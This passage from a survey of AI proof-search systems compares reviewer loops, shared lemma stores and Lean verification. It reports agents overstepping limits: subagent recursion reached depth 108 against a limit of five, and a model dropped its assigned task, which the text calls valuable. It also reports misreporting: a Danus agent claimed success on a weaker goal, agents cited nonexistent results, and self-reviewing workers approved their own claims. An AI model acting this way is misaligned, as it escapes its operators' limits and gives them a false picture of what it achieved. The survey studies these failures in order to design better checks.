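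*Interactive Error Correcting Codes Over Binary Erasure Channels* (Gupta, Kalai and Zhang, 2021) lets Bob reply. The adversary may now erase a fixed share of all the bits sent in both directions. Bob's replies help even though he has no information of his own to send. Alice first sends her codeword. If more than a quarter of it arrives, at most two messages fit what Bob received, and he needs only the bit at one position where they differ. Once Alice knows that position, she can send the bit repeatedly, and Bob needs only one copy to survive.

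Telling Alice the position is hard because an ordinary encoding of it would again fail if half were erased. In the simpler of their two protocols, Bob instead steers a counter that Alice keeps, over many exchanges, using four signals that differ from one another in two thirds of their bits. In each exchange Alice sends M bits and Bob sends 3M/8, for a total of 11M/8. If the adversary erases less than 6/11 of this total, which is 3M/4 bits, more than a quarter of Alice's bits arrive. To stop Bob from decoding them outright, the adversary must erase at least M/2 of them. It can then erase fewer than M/4 bits of Bob's reply, which is under two thirds of the reply, so Alice can read it. A more complicated protocol tolerates any share below 3/5.

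A short argument shows why no protocol can tolerate 2/3. Let p be the share of the bits that Alice sends. The adversary can erase all of them, at a cost of p. Or it can erase all of Bob's bits, which leaves an ordinary code, and then break that code by erasing half of Alice's bits. The second attack costs

(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

Both attacks require a share of 2/3 when p = 2/3, and for any other p one of them requires less. The best achievable share, α\*, therefore lies between 3/5 and 2/3. *A New Upper Bound on the Maximal Error Resilience* (2023) lists the same two bounds, and the exact value was still open when Xu and colleagues tried to find it.

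### Three gates and three runs

The researcher in Viva La Vida can search the web, start copies of itself on subproblems, and query a library of lemmas that all runs share. Its attempts meet three gates:

1. A coordinator decides whether the attempt claims to be complete, without judging whether it is correct.
2. If it does, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review it in parallel, and all three must approve.
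3. An extractor takes lemmas from every attempt and every review. It may take only statements that the text both states and proves, and it may not repair a proof. Another agent then adds them to the library, merges them with existing lemmas or skips them.

Each run used a different model as the researcher:

| Researcher's model | Hours | Cost | Attempts | Attempts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
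| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | $3,517 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | $1,947 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | $229 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 186.6 | $5,694 | 37 | 12 |

The GPT-5.4 run cost more than the other two runs combined, but the coordinator judged all ten of its attempts incomplete. No attempt passed review in any run, and Xu and colleagues report no progress on α\*.

### Missing verdicts counted as rejections

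The 12 reviewed attempts produced 36 reviews, ten of which, all from Claude, contained no mathematical judgment. In eight cases the program could not parse any output, and in two the call returned an error. The system stored all ten as "not approved", the same as a real rejection. Since approval had to be unanimous, ten of the 12 attempts could not have passed even if correct.

Both rules are sensible by themselves. A failed call should not let an unchecked proof through, and unanimity protects against a careless reviewer. Together they made the system reject almost everything regardless of its content. Nobody expects many approvals on an open problem, so the rejections looked like strict reviewing. Testing the system on a proof known to be correct would probably have exposed the fault.

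The fault did not change any of the 12 outcomes. GPT-5.4 gave a real verdict on every attempt and approved none, so no attempt would have won unanimous approval anyway. But the loop would usually have rejected a correct proof, because Claude returned a verdict only one time in six. Even if each of three reviewers independently failed to answer only 5% of the time, the loop would reject 14% of correct proofs because of missing verdicts.

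Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately and alerting the operator when one occurs. A simple rule would be:

```
if any reviewer rejects the proof:    return the objections
else if any verdict is missing:       retry, then alert the operator
else:                                 accept
```

A missing verdict then blocks acceptance without passing for criticism, and a real objection reaches the researcher without delay.

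The logs showed that another safeguard had failed unnoticed. The researcher's copies could start further copies, with an intended maximum depth of five. The GPT-5.4 run stayed within this limit, but the Claude run reached depth eight and the Gemini run reached depth 108.

### Three approved solutions

Gemini approved three of the 12 attempts, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. Each of the three claimed to prove that α\* = 2/3. In its praise, Gemini wrote "mathematically rigorous, complete, and elegantly resolves the open problem". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem.

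No expert has judged these three proofs, so calling them false acceptances relies on GPT-5.4's judgment and on the difficulty of the problem. Gemini found fatal flaws in another attempt, which claimed that α\* = 3/5, so it was not approving everything.

Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models was essential. That fits Stellar Colosseum's results on TCS-Bench, where critiques from a second model helped more than the first model's own review. But only two of the 12 attempts came from the Claude run, so Gemini gave at least one of the three approvals to work by a Gemini researcher. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the protection could have come from a different model, from a second opinion of any kind, or from not letting a model grade its own work.

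### Refutations stored as facts

The library gained 93 lemmas during the runs, 69 from proof attempts and 24 (26%) from reviews. One of the 24 reads: "Balancing p with 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." This sentence corrected the arithmetic in a failed proof and still relies on that proof's equation, but in the library it looks like an established result about the problem. In fact, α\* can't be 4/9, since even ordinary codes tolerate almost half.

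The extractor's rule works for proofs, where the author normally believes a statement that is followed by its justification. But reviewers often argue by contradiction. In the vertex cover example, a reviewer might write that if each of the 16 optimal vertices received at most two charges, greedy would take at most 32 vertices, but it takes 34. An extractor that dropped the "if" would store the false lemma that greedy takes at most 32 vertices on this graph, along with a short proof.

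Other stored lemmas were true but useless, such as 1 − p/2 > 3/5 when p = 2/3. They clutter search results and make the library look more substantial than it is.

The extractor did filter bad proofs. The library contained eight attempts from an earlier software test in which the researcher had instructions to invent an argument and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these and 3.82 from each genuine attempt. Nobody had designed a similar filter for reviews.

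Later researchers saw the lemmas taken from reviews. The library agent answered 1,469 queries, and 174 of its answers (11.8%) cited at least one of these lemmas. Of those 174 answers, 168 went to the GPT-5.4 run, which had no reviews of its own and received the lemmas through the shared library. It is unknown whether the lemmas did any harm, because finding out would require a comparison with runs that withhold them. The share may differ for other problems or extractors, since all the evidence comes from three runs on one problem.

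The 24 may not all have been refutations, either. Xu and colleagues count all 36 reviews as critiques of rejected attempts, but Gemini approved the proof in three of them. A lemma taken from an approval of a flawed proof could be worse than one taken from a refutation.

The simplest remedy is to stop extracting lemmas from reviews, but this would lose counterexamples and other useful results. Xu and colleagues also suggest labelling each such lemma with the attempt it helped to refute, marking lemmas from rejected attempts as provisional, and filtering out trivial ones. Viva La Vida already stored the links between attempts, reviews and lemmas but never used them when adding to the library. Labels would preserve the most information if later agents read them.

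### Bolzano: three documents

Bolzano was developed mainly at Charles University in Prague. In each round, one or more researchers work on the problem in parallel, and the reviewer then reads all their answers (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026, *Bolzano*). Every agent can read three shared documents, but only the reviewer can change them. The notes hold ideas, conjectures and failed approaches, the proofs document holds detailed arguments, and the output document is a status report for the user.

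The second paper titled *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. The reviewer returns feedback, a list of blocking problems, and text to append to each document or replace it with. A program checks the format of this response but not the mathematics. Neither paper describes a separate list of objections with their status, so an objection survives in the documents only while the reviewer keeps it there. The reviewer has the reasons for its criticisms available when it writes the notes, so it is less likely than Viva La Vida's extractor to turn a refutation into a fact.

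A false lemma spreads easily once the reviewer has put it in the proofs document, because every agent reads that document in the next round. Zámečník and colleagues warn that later agents may repeat the lemma with growing confidence. The reviewer also combines the researchers' ideas, so in later rounds it partly judges its own text. The loop has no acceptance rule and stops after a preset number of rounds, so "completed" means only that the rounds are over.

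The first study reports eight results that experts checked, most of them in theoretical computer science. By the researchers' own classification, six were publishable and five essentially autonomous. One concerns binary search trees, which store n ordered keys and can rearrange themselves between searches. The cost of a series of searches is the number of nodes the tree touches. Suppose that two series X and Y of m searches each would cost C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> separately. Bolzano proved that a tree can alternate between them at a cost of at most a constant times

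(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + m + n) · log log n.

The proof uses Wilber's first bound W, a known lower bound on the cost of a series of searches. Bolzano showed that W for the alternating series is at most 3W(X) + 3W(Y) + 2m. The costs C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> bound W(X) and W(Y) from above, up to constants. The Tango tree, a known data structure, can serve any series at a cost of about log log n times the sum of W and the series' length, which gives the result.

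Another result shows how much a hint can matter. A function that shortens its input must send two different inputs to the same output, and the problems in the class PWPP reduce to finding one such collision. The open question was whether repeated searches, each depending on the last answer, could solve more problems than a single search. Bolzano suggested a problem that repeated searches should solve but a single search should not, but its first proof was flawed. A researcher told it to discard its case analysis and try a different strategy. Four more rounds produced a nearly complete proof that repeated searches do solve more when the algorithm can only query the function.

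The second study ran Bolzano without such hints on about 3,800 problems that language models had extracted from research papers. Each round used a single researcher, and no agent in the loop could search the web or run code.

| Source of problems | Problems | Promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC 2026 papers | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier FOCS, SODA and STOC papers | 900 | 57 | about 40 |
| Recent preprints on combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | about 90 |
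| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | about 80 |

The low figure for STOC 2026 reflects stricter counting. It includes only solutions that the team checked carefully and the original papers' authors confirmed, although for two of the four, those authors reviewed only the main idea. The other figures are estimates that rely partly on language models' judgments. Nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that Bolzano had not marked as promising.

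One of the four confirmed results compares two ways of representing a logical formula by a matrix. The formula is true if a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are both true for at least one i from 1 to m. One representation needs 2m rows, while the other needs exactly m · 2<sup>m</sup>. For m = 20, the first needs 40 rows and the second about 21 million.

Neither study compares Bolzano with the same models used directly, so they don't show how much the documents contributed.

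### RMA: a store of issues and claims

In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the value of the record more directly. Their system, from Georgia Tech, stores proof versions, objections, earlier attempts, literature, definitions and strategic ideas as separate types of entries. Agents receive only the entries relevant to their task. They return results in a fixed form, and the orchestrator writes these to the store.

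Each round, RMA's reviewers look for gaps, judge whether the proof is complete, and check whether it relies on a reading that makes the problem trivial. The last check targets the fault found in 50 of Aletheia's gradable solutions to Erdős problems. A program works out which claims depend on which. For each objection, the reviewers record the claim, the defect, the required repair and one of four levels of severity. The researcher addresses the most severe objections first and, when several are equally severe, starts with those that affect the most unresolved claims.

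RMA cannot declare a problem solved while a critical objection is open, but an objection closes as soon as the researcher's repair goes into the proof, without anyone checking that the repair answers it. The reviewers read the whole proof again in the next round and file a new objection if they still see a defect. In the vertex cover example, adding the rule that passes a third charge to another vertex would close the objection, and the reviewers would have to find the flaw again in its new form.

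RMA runs its gap-finding agent three times per round and keeps only the gaps that at least two runs report. This reduces false alarms but can discard a subtle error that only one run reports, which Stellar Colosseum's global review would have kept.

The researcher is instructed to leave correct parts of the proof unchanged, so a false lemma that the reviewers miss will probably stay in. But the reviewers have another chance to find it in each new round, whereas Viva La Vida never reviews a lemma again after storing it.

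To test the store, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with written summaries and left the rest of RMA unchanged. Mathematicians who did not know which version had written each proof judged both versions on 30 research problems with known solutions. They passed 25 proofs from the full system and 16 from the version with summaries. On 13 problems only the full system's proof passed, and on four only the other version's did. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This evidence is moderate, but the test changed only the memory, and none of the comparisons for Bolzano or Viva La Vida did that.

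Language models also graded the full system against versions with less memory, from 0 to 10. The full system scored 8.5, a version that remembered only the previous round scored 4.8, and one with no memory between rounds scored 2.6. The graders included the model that RMA runs on.

RMA's other results are mostly outside theoretical computer science. On SOOHAK Challenge Hard, a private set of 40 problems, the organisers ran every system themselves. RMA solved 42.5% of the problems, GPT-5.5 solved 35%, and RMA's base model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 12.5%, though RMA could use more computation than the single models.

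RMA also solved eight of ten problems in each of the first two FirstProof batches, according to experts invited by Zhao and colleagues. For the second batch, these experts accepted seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and three from the single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas the official referees had accepted six and five, respectively. RMA's eight is therefore not directly comparable with the official scores. The invited experts accepted four solutions from a plain loop of criticism and revision with the same model and budget.

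### Danus: a graph of accepted facts

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is built on Rethlas, separates what the reviewer has accepted from everything else. A main agent directs three to nine researchers, called workers, each of which tries to prove one claim at a time. A fresh reviewer checks each submission. If it approves, the claim becomes a fact in a shared graph, together with its proof and links to the facts it uses. Plans, failed attempts and counterexamples go into a separate memory that doesn't count as established.

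Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a guide by one of Danus's developers, sets out what each agent may do:

| Action | Main agent | Worker | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the separate memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit a claim | No | Yes | No |
| Decide whether a claim becomes a fact | No | No | Yes |

The software enforces these limits by giving each agent only the tools it may use, because an agent could ignore instructions. The 4/9 calculation from Viva La Vida could enter the graph only if a worker submitted it as a claim with a proof and the reviewer accepted the proof.

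The graph holds only facts, so it doesn't record objections. The worker receives the reviewer's criticism and tries again until the claim passes or the main agent gives the worker another task. If someone later finds a fact to be wrong, Danus removes it and every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

Until then, a false fact can spread widely, because workers rely on existing facts without proving them again. The largest run produced 3,157 facts in five days, and 664 of them support the final theorem. If each accepted fact independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 664 were right would be 51%. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, it would be only 0.1%. A single wrong fact need not ruin the theorem, but the reviewer still has to be very reliable.

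Liu and colleagues report almost no false acceptances, but although experts checked the finished papers, nothing suggests that anyone read the roughly 2,500 other facts from the largest run. The reviewer also assumes that published sources are correct. In one project, a source gave a wrong definition of "nilpotent", and the error reached a finished manuscript before experts noticed it. Danus then removed 23 facts, found a correct source and rebuilt the proof.

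A paper can be wrong even when the facts it draws on are correct, so a reviewer also checks each complete manuscript. In another project, Danus garbled a key lemma when it condensed several correct facts into prose, and the reviewer caught the error.

Neither check reliably prevents objective drift. The largest run was supposed to construct an object with whole-number coefficients, but the main agent declared success with a version that allowed fractions. The reviewer had judged each claim as stated, and the main agent decided whether the claims included the target. The human experts pointed out the discrepancy, and Danus then solved the original problem.

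Danus's six published case studies are in algebraic geometry, singularity theory and combinatorics. It has no reported results in theoretical computer science. In the simplest case study, it proved a conjecture about the sequence with a<sub>1</sub> = 1 in which each later term a<sub>n</sub> is the sum of (k + 1) · a<sub>k</sub> · a<sub>n−k</sub> for k from 1 to n − 1. The terms grow like c · n! · n<sup>4</sup>, with c ≈ 0.005428. The proof took about 90 minutes and 100 facts, with no mathematical help from people. Rethlas had failed three times on the problem behind Danus's largest run, using the same researcher and reviewer models as Danus. But Danus used far more computation, so the graph may not fully explain its success.

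Its successor Pharos, designed for stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, gives workers harder claims and one to two hours for each. One Pharos run produced 273 facts, of which the final proof uses four. Using fewer facts leaves fewer places for errors, though longer proofs are harder to review. Liu also describes a stricter reviewer, OSVerify, in which one agent points out possible errors and another decides whether each is real. In a test on FirstProof solutions with a deliberately weak model, OSVerify rejected 58% of flawed proofs while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. Under the same limit, a vote among 16 ordinary reviews rejected 36% of flawed proofs.

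*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* presents Ansatz, which extends Danus's design with a second graph for plans, obstacles and counterexamples. Labelled links such as "refutes" and "blocks" connect them, so a refutation stays attached to the claim it refutes. In one experiment, the Ansatz team removed the separate reviewer and let workers approve their own claims. The workers rejected three of 831 submissions. A fresh reviewer later checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20.

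## Proofs checked by computer and what they leave to reviewers

Danus is only as reliable as the language model that reviews its facts. If the researcher writes its proofs in Lean instead, a program checks every step and rejects a wrong argument, however persuasive it is. But the program can't determine whether the theorem is the intended one, so the drift that QED looks for in prose can also happen in Lean. The program also can't determine whether the result is new or useful.

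### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof, which the researcher usually builds from short commands called tactics. Lean displays the goals that remain after each tactic. When none remain, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. The researcher can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, so the researcher can sketch a long proof as a chain of lemmas and prove them one at a time.

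With Lean as the reviewer, the basic loop looks like this:

```
input: Lean statement T, budget

repeat:
    proof  = researcher(T, proof, errors)
    errors = Lean(T, proof)
until there are no errors and no sorry, or the budget runs out
```

Like a good objection, a Lean error message identifies where the problem is and what it is. In round 1 of the vertex cover example, the researcher would have had to prove that no optimal vertex receives a third charge, and Lean would have listed this as an open goal until the researcher proved it. But Lean would not have produced the graph on which the greedy algorithm takes 34 vertices. It shows only that a step is unproved, so a researcher can use up its whole budget trying to prove a false lemma. Lean can also reject a correct idea because the researcher wrote it in too little detail.

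The main advantage of Lean over a language-model reviewer is that extra attempts don't increase the risk of accepting a flawed proof. Barring a bug in its kernel, Lean rejects every flawed proof, even across ten thousand attempts, so a system can keep trying hard problems for as long as its budget allows.

The program around Lean has to check that an agent hasn't edited the theorem or assumed what it couldn't prove. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a system that stores the original statement and counts a run as solved only if the statement is unchanged and the proof contains no `sorry` and no new axiom. *ShannonProver* (2026) applies the same principle to cryptography with another proof checker, EasyCrypt. Its agents choose the proof steps and EasyCrypt decides whether they are valid, so an agent's mistakes waste time but don't lead to an invalid proof being accepted.

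### A theorem that is weaker than it looks

Suppose somebody translates the vertex cover task into Lean like this:

```
def IsCover {V : Type} (G : SimpleGraph V) (C : Finset V) : Prop :=
  ∀ u v, G.Adj u v → u ∈ C ∨ v ∈ C

theorem two_approx {V : Type} [Fintype V] (G : SimpleGraph V) :
    ∃ C : Finset V, IsCover G C ∧
      ∀ D : Finset V, IsCover G D → C.card ≤ 2 * D.card := by
  sorry
```

In words, every finite graph has a cover C that is at most twice as large as any cover D. This statement compiles and looks like the guarantee from the task, but it is trivially true because C can be the smallest cover. The proof needs no algorithm, and the statement would still hold with a factor of 1 instead of 2. The translation omits the requirement that a polynomial-time algorithm finds C.

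A Lean statement that asks only for a function turning every graph into a cover doesn't limit running time, because the function may try all 2<sup>n</sup> sets of vertices. A faithful statement needs a model of computation that counts steps, and the order of its quantifiers matters. The task requires one polynomial p that bounds the number of steps on every graph. If the statement allows a different polynomial for each graph, any algorithm that always stops meets the bound, because p can be a constant chosen to fit that graph.

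Large projects have the same weakness. OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and Liu notes a dispute over whether its formal statement captures the informal one. Lean can't settle this, so a mathematician has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the whole proof.

### AlphaProof Nexus

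In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars of computing each. Two of the nine, both parts of problem 12, had been open for 56 years. For each solution, experts had to compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture but did not have to check the proof. In Aletheia's run, by contrast, mathematicians had to grade 200 solutions to find 13 that answered the intended question.

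The system receives a Lean file in which the proof is missing and markers surround the parts it may edit. For a yes-or-no question, the answer is one of those parts, so the agent can try to prove either answer.

In problem 125, for example, A is the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the same for base 4. The problem asks whether the sums a + b make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The agent proved that they do not, in the sense that their share of the numbers up to N comes arbitrarily close to zero for some large N. Its proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4. Counting alone would allow a positive share, because A has roughly N<sup>0.63</sup> members up to N and B has roughly N<sup>0.5</sup>, which gives more pairs than there are numbers up to N.

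Tsoukalas and colleagues built a basic agent and a full one. The basic agent has no reviewer agent. In it, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently, each editing its proof, compiling it and responding to the error messages. If a copy ends a session without a proof, it leaves a comment for its next session on what it learned.

The full agent adds AlphaProof, an older system trained to prove or disprove Lean statements, and a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper Gemini model ranks the unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty to decide which to develop further. This model does part of a reviewer's work but can't accept a proof, so a bad judgment only wastes computation.

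The basic agent also solved all nine problems. It cost about half as much as the full agent on most of them, but two to five times as much on problems 125 and 138. This comparison favors the full agent, because the nine problems are the ones it had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344. Neither AlphaProof alone nor versions of the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine, so the strength of the language model seems to have mattered more than the coordination.

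In the failed runs, the agent made mistakes that also occur in prose proofs. It often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other attempts, it relied on "established results" that do not exist. A reviewer of a prose proof might have missed either mistake, but here each such lemma still contained a `sorry`, so Lean marked the proof as unfinished.

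Lean did not catch errors in the problem statements. The first versions of problems 125 and 741(i) used the wrong kind of density, which the team noticed only after the agent had proved them. The team corrected both, and the agent solved the corrected versions. The agent also settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that the question was about complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it was correct.

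Tests can expose some bad translations before the search begins. Gemini wrote Lean statements for 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and the agent first had to prove that each definition produced the sequence's known first terms. The agent then proved 44 conjectures that people later judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved. Checking first terms tests only the definition of the sequence, so a conjecture about it can still have the wrong quantifiers.

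### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the internal model received only a single prompt for most of the problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, included a Lean certificate for every result.

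OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). It withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error, which Lean normally catches in a derivation. Liu later ran the reviewer OSVerify, with GPT-6 Astra, on 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts and found mistakes in all of them. These mistakes don't necessarily make the theorems false, but they suggest that the few early withdrawals and repairs are a poor measure of how many errors remain.

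Even a complete set of Lean proofs would leave work for people. Lean cannot check where an idea came from, for example, and after the August release, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

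Problems in theoretical computer science were more likely than others in the collection to have a complete Lean proof. Only 22 of the 121 lacked one.

### Turing Agent

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three of those 22 to test a system that turns prose proofs into Lean. The system has one kind of agent for statements and another for proofs. The statement agent translates the theorem, compiles it, and checks whether the translation keeps the original's assumptions, quantifiers and conclusion. This check includes the full text of any new definition, since a wrong definition can change what a theorem means even when its wording looks right. After the check, the main statement no longer changes.

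The proof agents then split the theorem into smaller claims. Before they work on these, Lean has to verify that the claims together imply the theorem. A badly translated intermediate claim can therefore waste effort but can't make the final theorem wrong, so Turing Agent does not review them all. A proof agent requests a review when it is unsure what a new concept means, or when a claim might change the scope of the argument. It may not request one if it is confident in a mistaken interpretation, but this also only wastes effort.

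Chen and colleagues tested the translation of statements on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science:

| Model | Turing Agent: compiled | Turing Agent: judged faithful | Claude Code: judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 139 (97%) | 82 (57%) | 58 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 142 (99%) | 88 (62%) | 42 (29%) |

Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, here running the same two models. Turing Agent does much better, but about 40% of its statements that compiled did not mean the same thing as the original theorem. It returns a statement only after its own review has passed, so that review presumably accepted most of the unfaithful ones. False acceptance is now a problem with the statement rather than the proof. The judge was also a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and may have passed some unfaithful statements and rejected some faithful ones.

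On 248 theorems that already had a Lean statement, the extra machinery made little difference. Turing Agent proved about 83% whether it used GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code proved six fewer theorems than Turing Agent when both used GLM-5.3, and ten more when both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The three tasks from OpenAI's collection varied in how much work remained. The first concerns formulas in which the order of multiplication matters. If x and y are numbers, xy − yx is always zero, so substituting numbers can't distinguish this formula from the zero formula. Substituting matrices can, and the theorem provides one fixed set of matrices that gives a nonzero result for every nonzero formula up to a given size. OpenAI's Lean files already contained the core of the proof, and Turing Agent mainly had to connect two ways of representing formulas.

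The heading of this case states the result "in every positive characteristic", meaning for number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The Lean proof instead covers characteristic zero, which includes the ordinary fractions. Chen and colleagues explain this in the text, but a reader who saw only the heading and the word "verified" would think Lean had checked the result for positive characteristic.

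In the second task, OpenAI had left one lemma unfinished in a proof about random hypergraphs, which generalize graphs by letting an edge join three or more points. The lemma bounds how much a property can vary from one random hypergraph to another, in terms of how often changing a single edge changes the property. Turing Agent proved it using 27 auxiliary claims.

The third task was by far the largest. A program adds random conditions of the form "at least one of these three holds" on n true-or-false variables until no assignment satisfies them all. The theorem bounds the variance of the number of conditions added. The new bound is a constant times n, and the earlier one was n log n. Large parts of the argument had no Lean proof, and Turing Agent completed the Lean proof with 108 auxiliary claims. In all three tasks it had a written proof to follow, so it succeeded at translating and repairing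 proofs rather than discovering them.

### A fixed program as the orchestrator

When a loop works with prose proofs, the orchestrator has to interpret the reviews, and a model doing this can misread or shorten an objection. Lean's output is definite enough for an ordinary program to act on.

The *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes such a system, built for a theoretical computer science contest at ICML, a machine learning conference. Six language-model agents split the theorem into lemmas, look for counterexamples, prove each lemma, build what Lean's library lacks and assemble the pieces. A fixed script determines which agent works next and passes on each diagnostic message verbatim, so that error details aren't lost in a summary.

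The system solved 30 of the 34 problems without human help in the coordination, according to its developers' own Lean checks. Those 30 were worth 600 of the 1,000 points, an average of 20 each, while the four it missed were worth an average of 100.

A fixed script is predictable, and a developer can test it, but it repeats the same mistakes on every run. Viva La Vida's program, for example, recorded missing verdicts as rejections. A script also follows only the branches that someone wrote in advance, which may be a handicap when a plan fails in an unforeseen way.

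### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent. Computer scientists hypothesized that neither can be lowered, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too.

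*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms that take on the order of n<sup>1.9992</sup> and n<sup>2.9995</sup> steps, respectively, when the inputs are whole numbers of moderate size. An internal Anthropic model discovered the method. The result matters because it shows the exponents can be below 2 and 3. The 3SUM algorithm has no practical use yet, because the new exponent saves less than 2% for a billion numbers and the constants hidden in the bound are enormous.

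The new algorithm computes selected entries of the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Suppose that only N²/√D entries are needed. Computing them one at a time takes D steps each, or N²√D in total, and just writing down the whole product takes N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D<sup>1/18</sup> steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The algorithm starts from a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, whose calculations branch like a tree and end in single multiplications. It skips every branch that no needed entry depends on. The hard part is showing that few enough multiplications remain, which is true because the needed entries share most of them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed.

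Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind. They did so to prove that the matrix problem must be hard, but the same conversions now turn a fast matrix algorithm into fast algorithms for the original problems.

An Anthropic employee using the model to investigate open problems in cryptography had asked it to verify and improve some constructions that rely on the hardness of a related graph problem. The model instead developed the algorithm, first for random inputs and then for all inputs. A reviewer like those in Algorithmist and QED, which are told to compare the result with the task, might have sent it back for drifting. Drift is a fault when the user needs the original theorem, but here the new result was far more valuable than the one requested.

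Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified it and replaced the model's conversion from one of the intermediate problems with known conversions. They also added a version that answers queries one at a time, which partly refutes three more conjectures. After they finished writing, an Anthropic model proved the main results in Lean. The Lean proof covers the whole-number versions of both problems, but the paper does not list the real-number versions or the query version among the formalized results.

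Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different fast algorithm for 3SUM that fits in about five pages and avoids matrix multiplication. It also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do for more than three. A Lean proof certifies the first algorithm but does not show that a simpler one exists.

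### Whether elaborate loops are still needed

Several of these results came from simple set-ups. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus had no reviewer, no shared record and at most a minimal orchestrator. *Eureka* (2026) presents a public service in which an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, revises its proofs in response to Lean's messages. Without special training, the model proved 670 of 672 problems from a university mathematics contest. OpenAI attributes its disproof of the unit distance conjecture to a general-purpose model with no scaffolding for searching through proof strategies.

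The case for more structure is strongest on the hardest problems and where Lean can't help. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus saved money on two difficult problems, and Turing Agent's advantage was in translating statements. Liu also reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry even with an expert's guidance, while Pharos found one in 20 hours with the same model and no help. However, Liu helped develop several of the systems in this comparison and chose the examples, and Pharos probably used more computation.

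We can't settle the question from the most famous results, because little is public about how the models worked. OpenAI estimates that each of its October results took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But the model is unreleased, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some researchers have complained about this. Even when a result came from a single prompt, the model could have written one proof, or written many and had copies of itself review them.

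Alman and Vassilevska Williams disclose the original assignment for the 3SUM result and report that the session ran without human input and produced 16 million output tokens. Kulkarni's results with Algorithmist typically took close to a million tokens in total, so the 3SUM session had room for many drafts and reviews. The 3SUM paper identifies the model as an internal research version of Claude, but does not specify which version or describe its tools. It also does not mention whether several agents took part, whether any of them reviewed the work, or how many other problems the employee tried.
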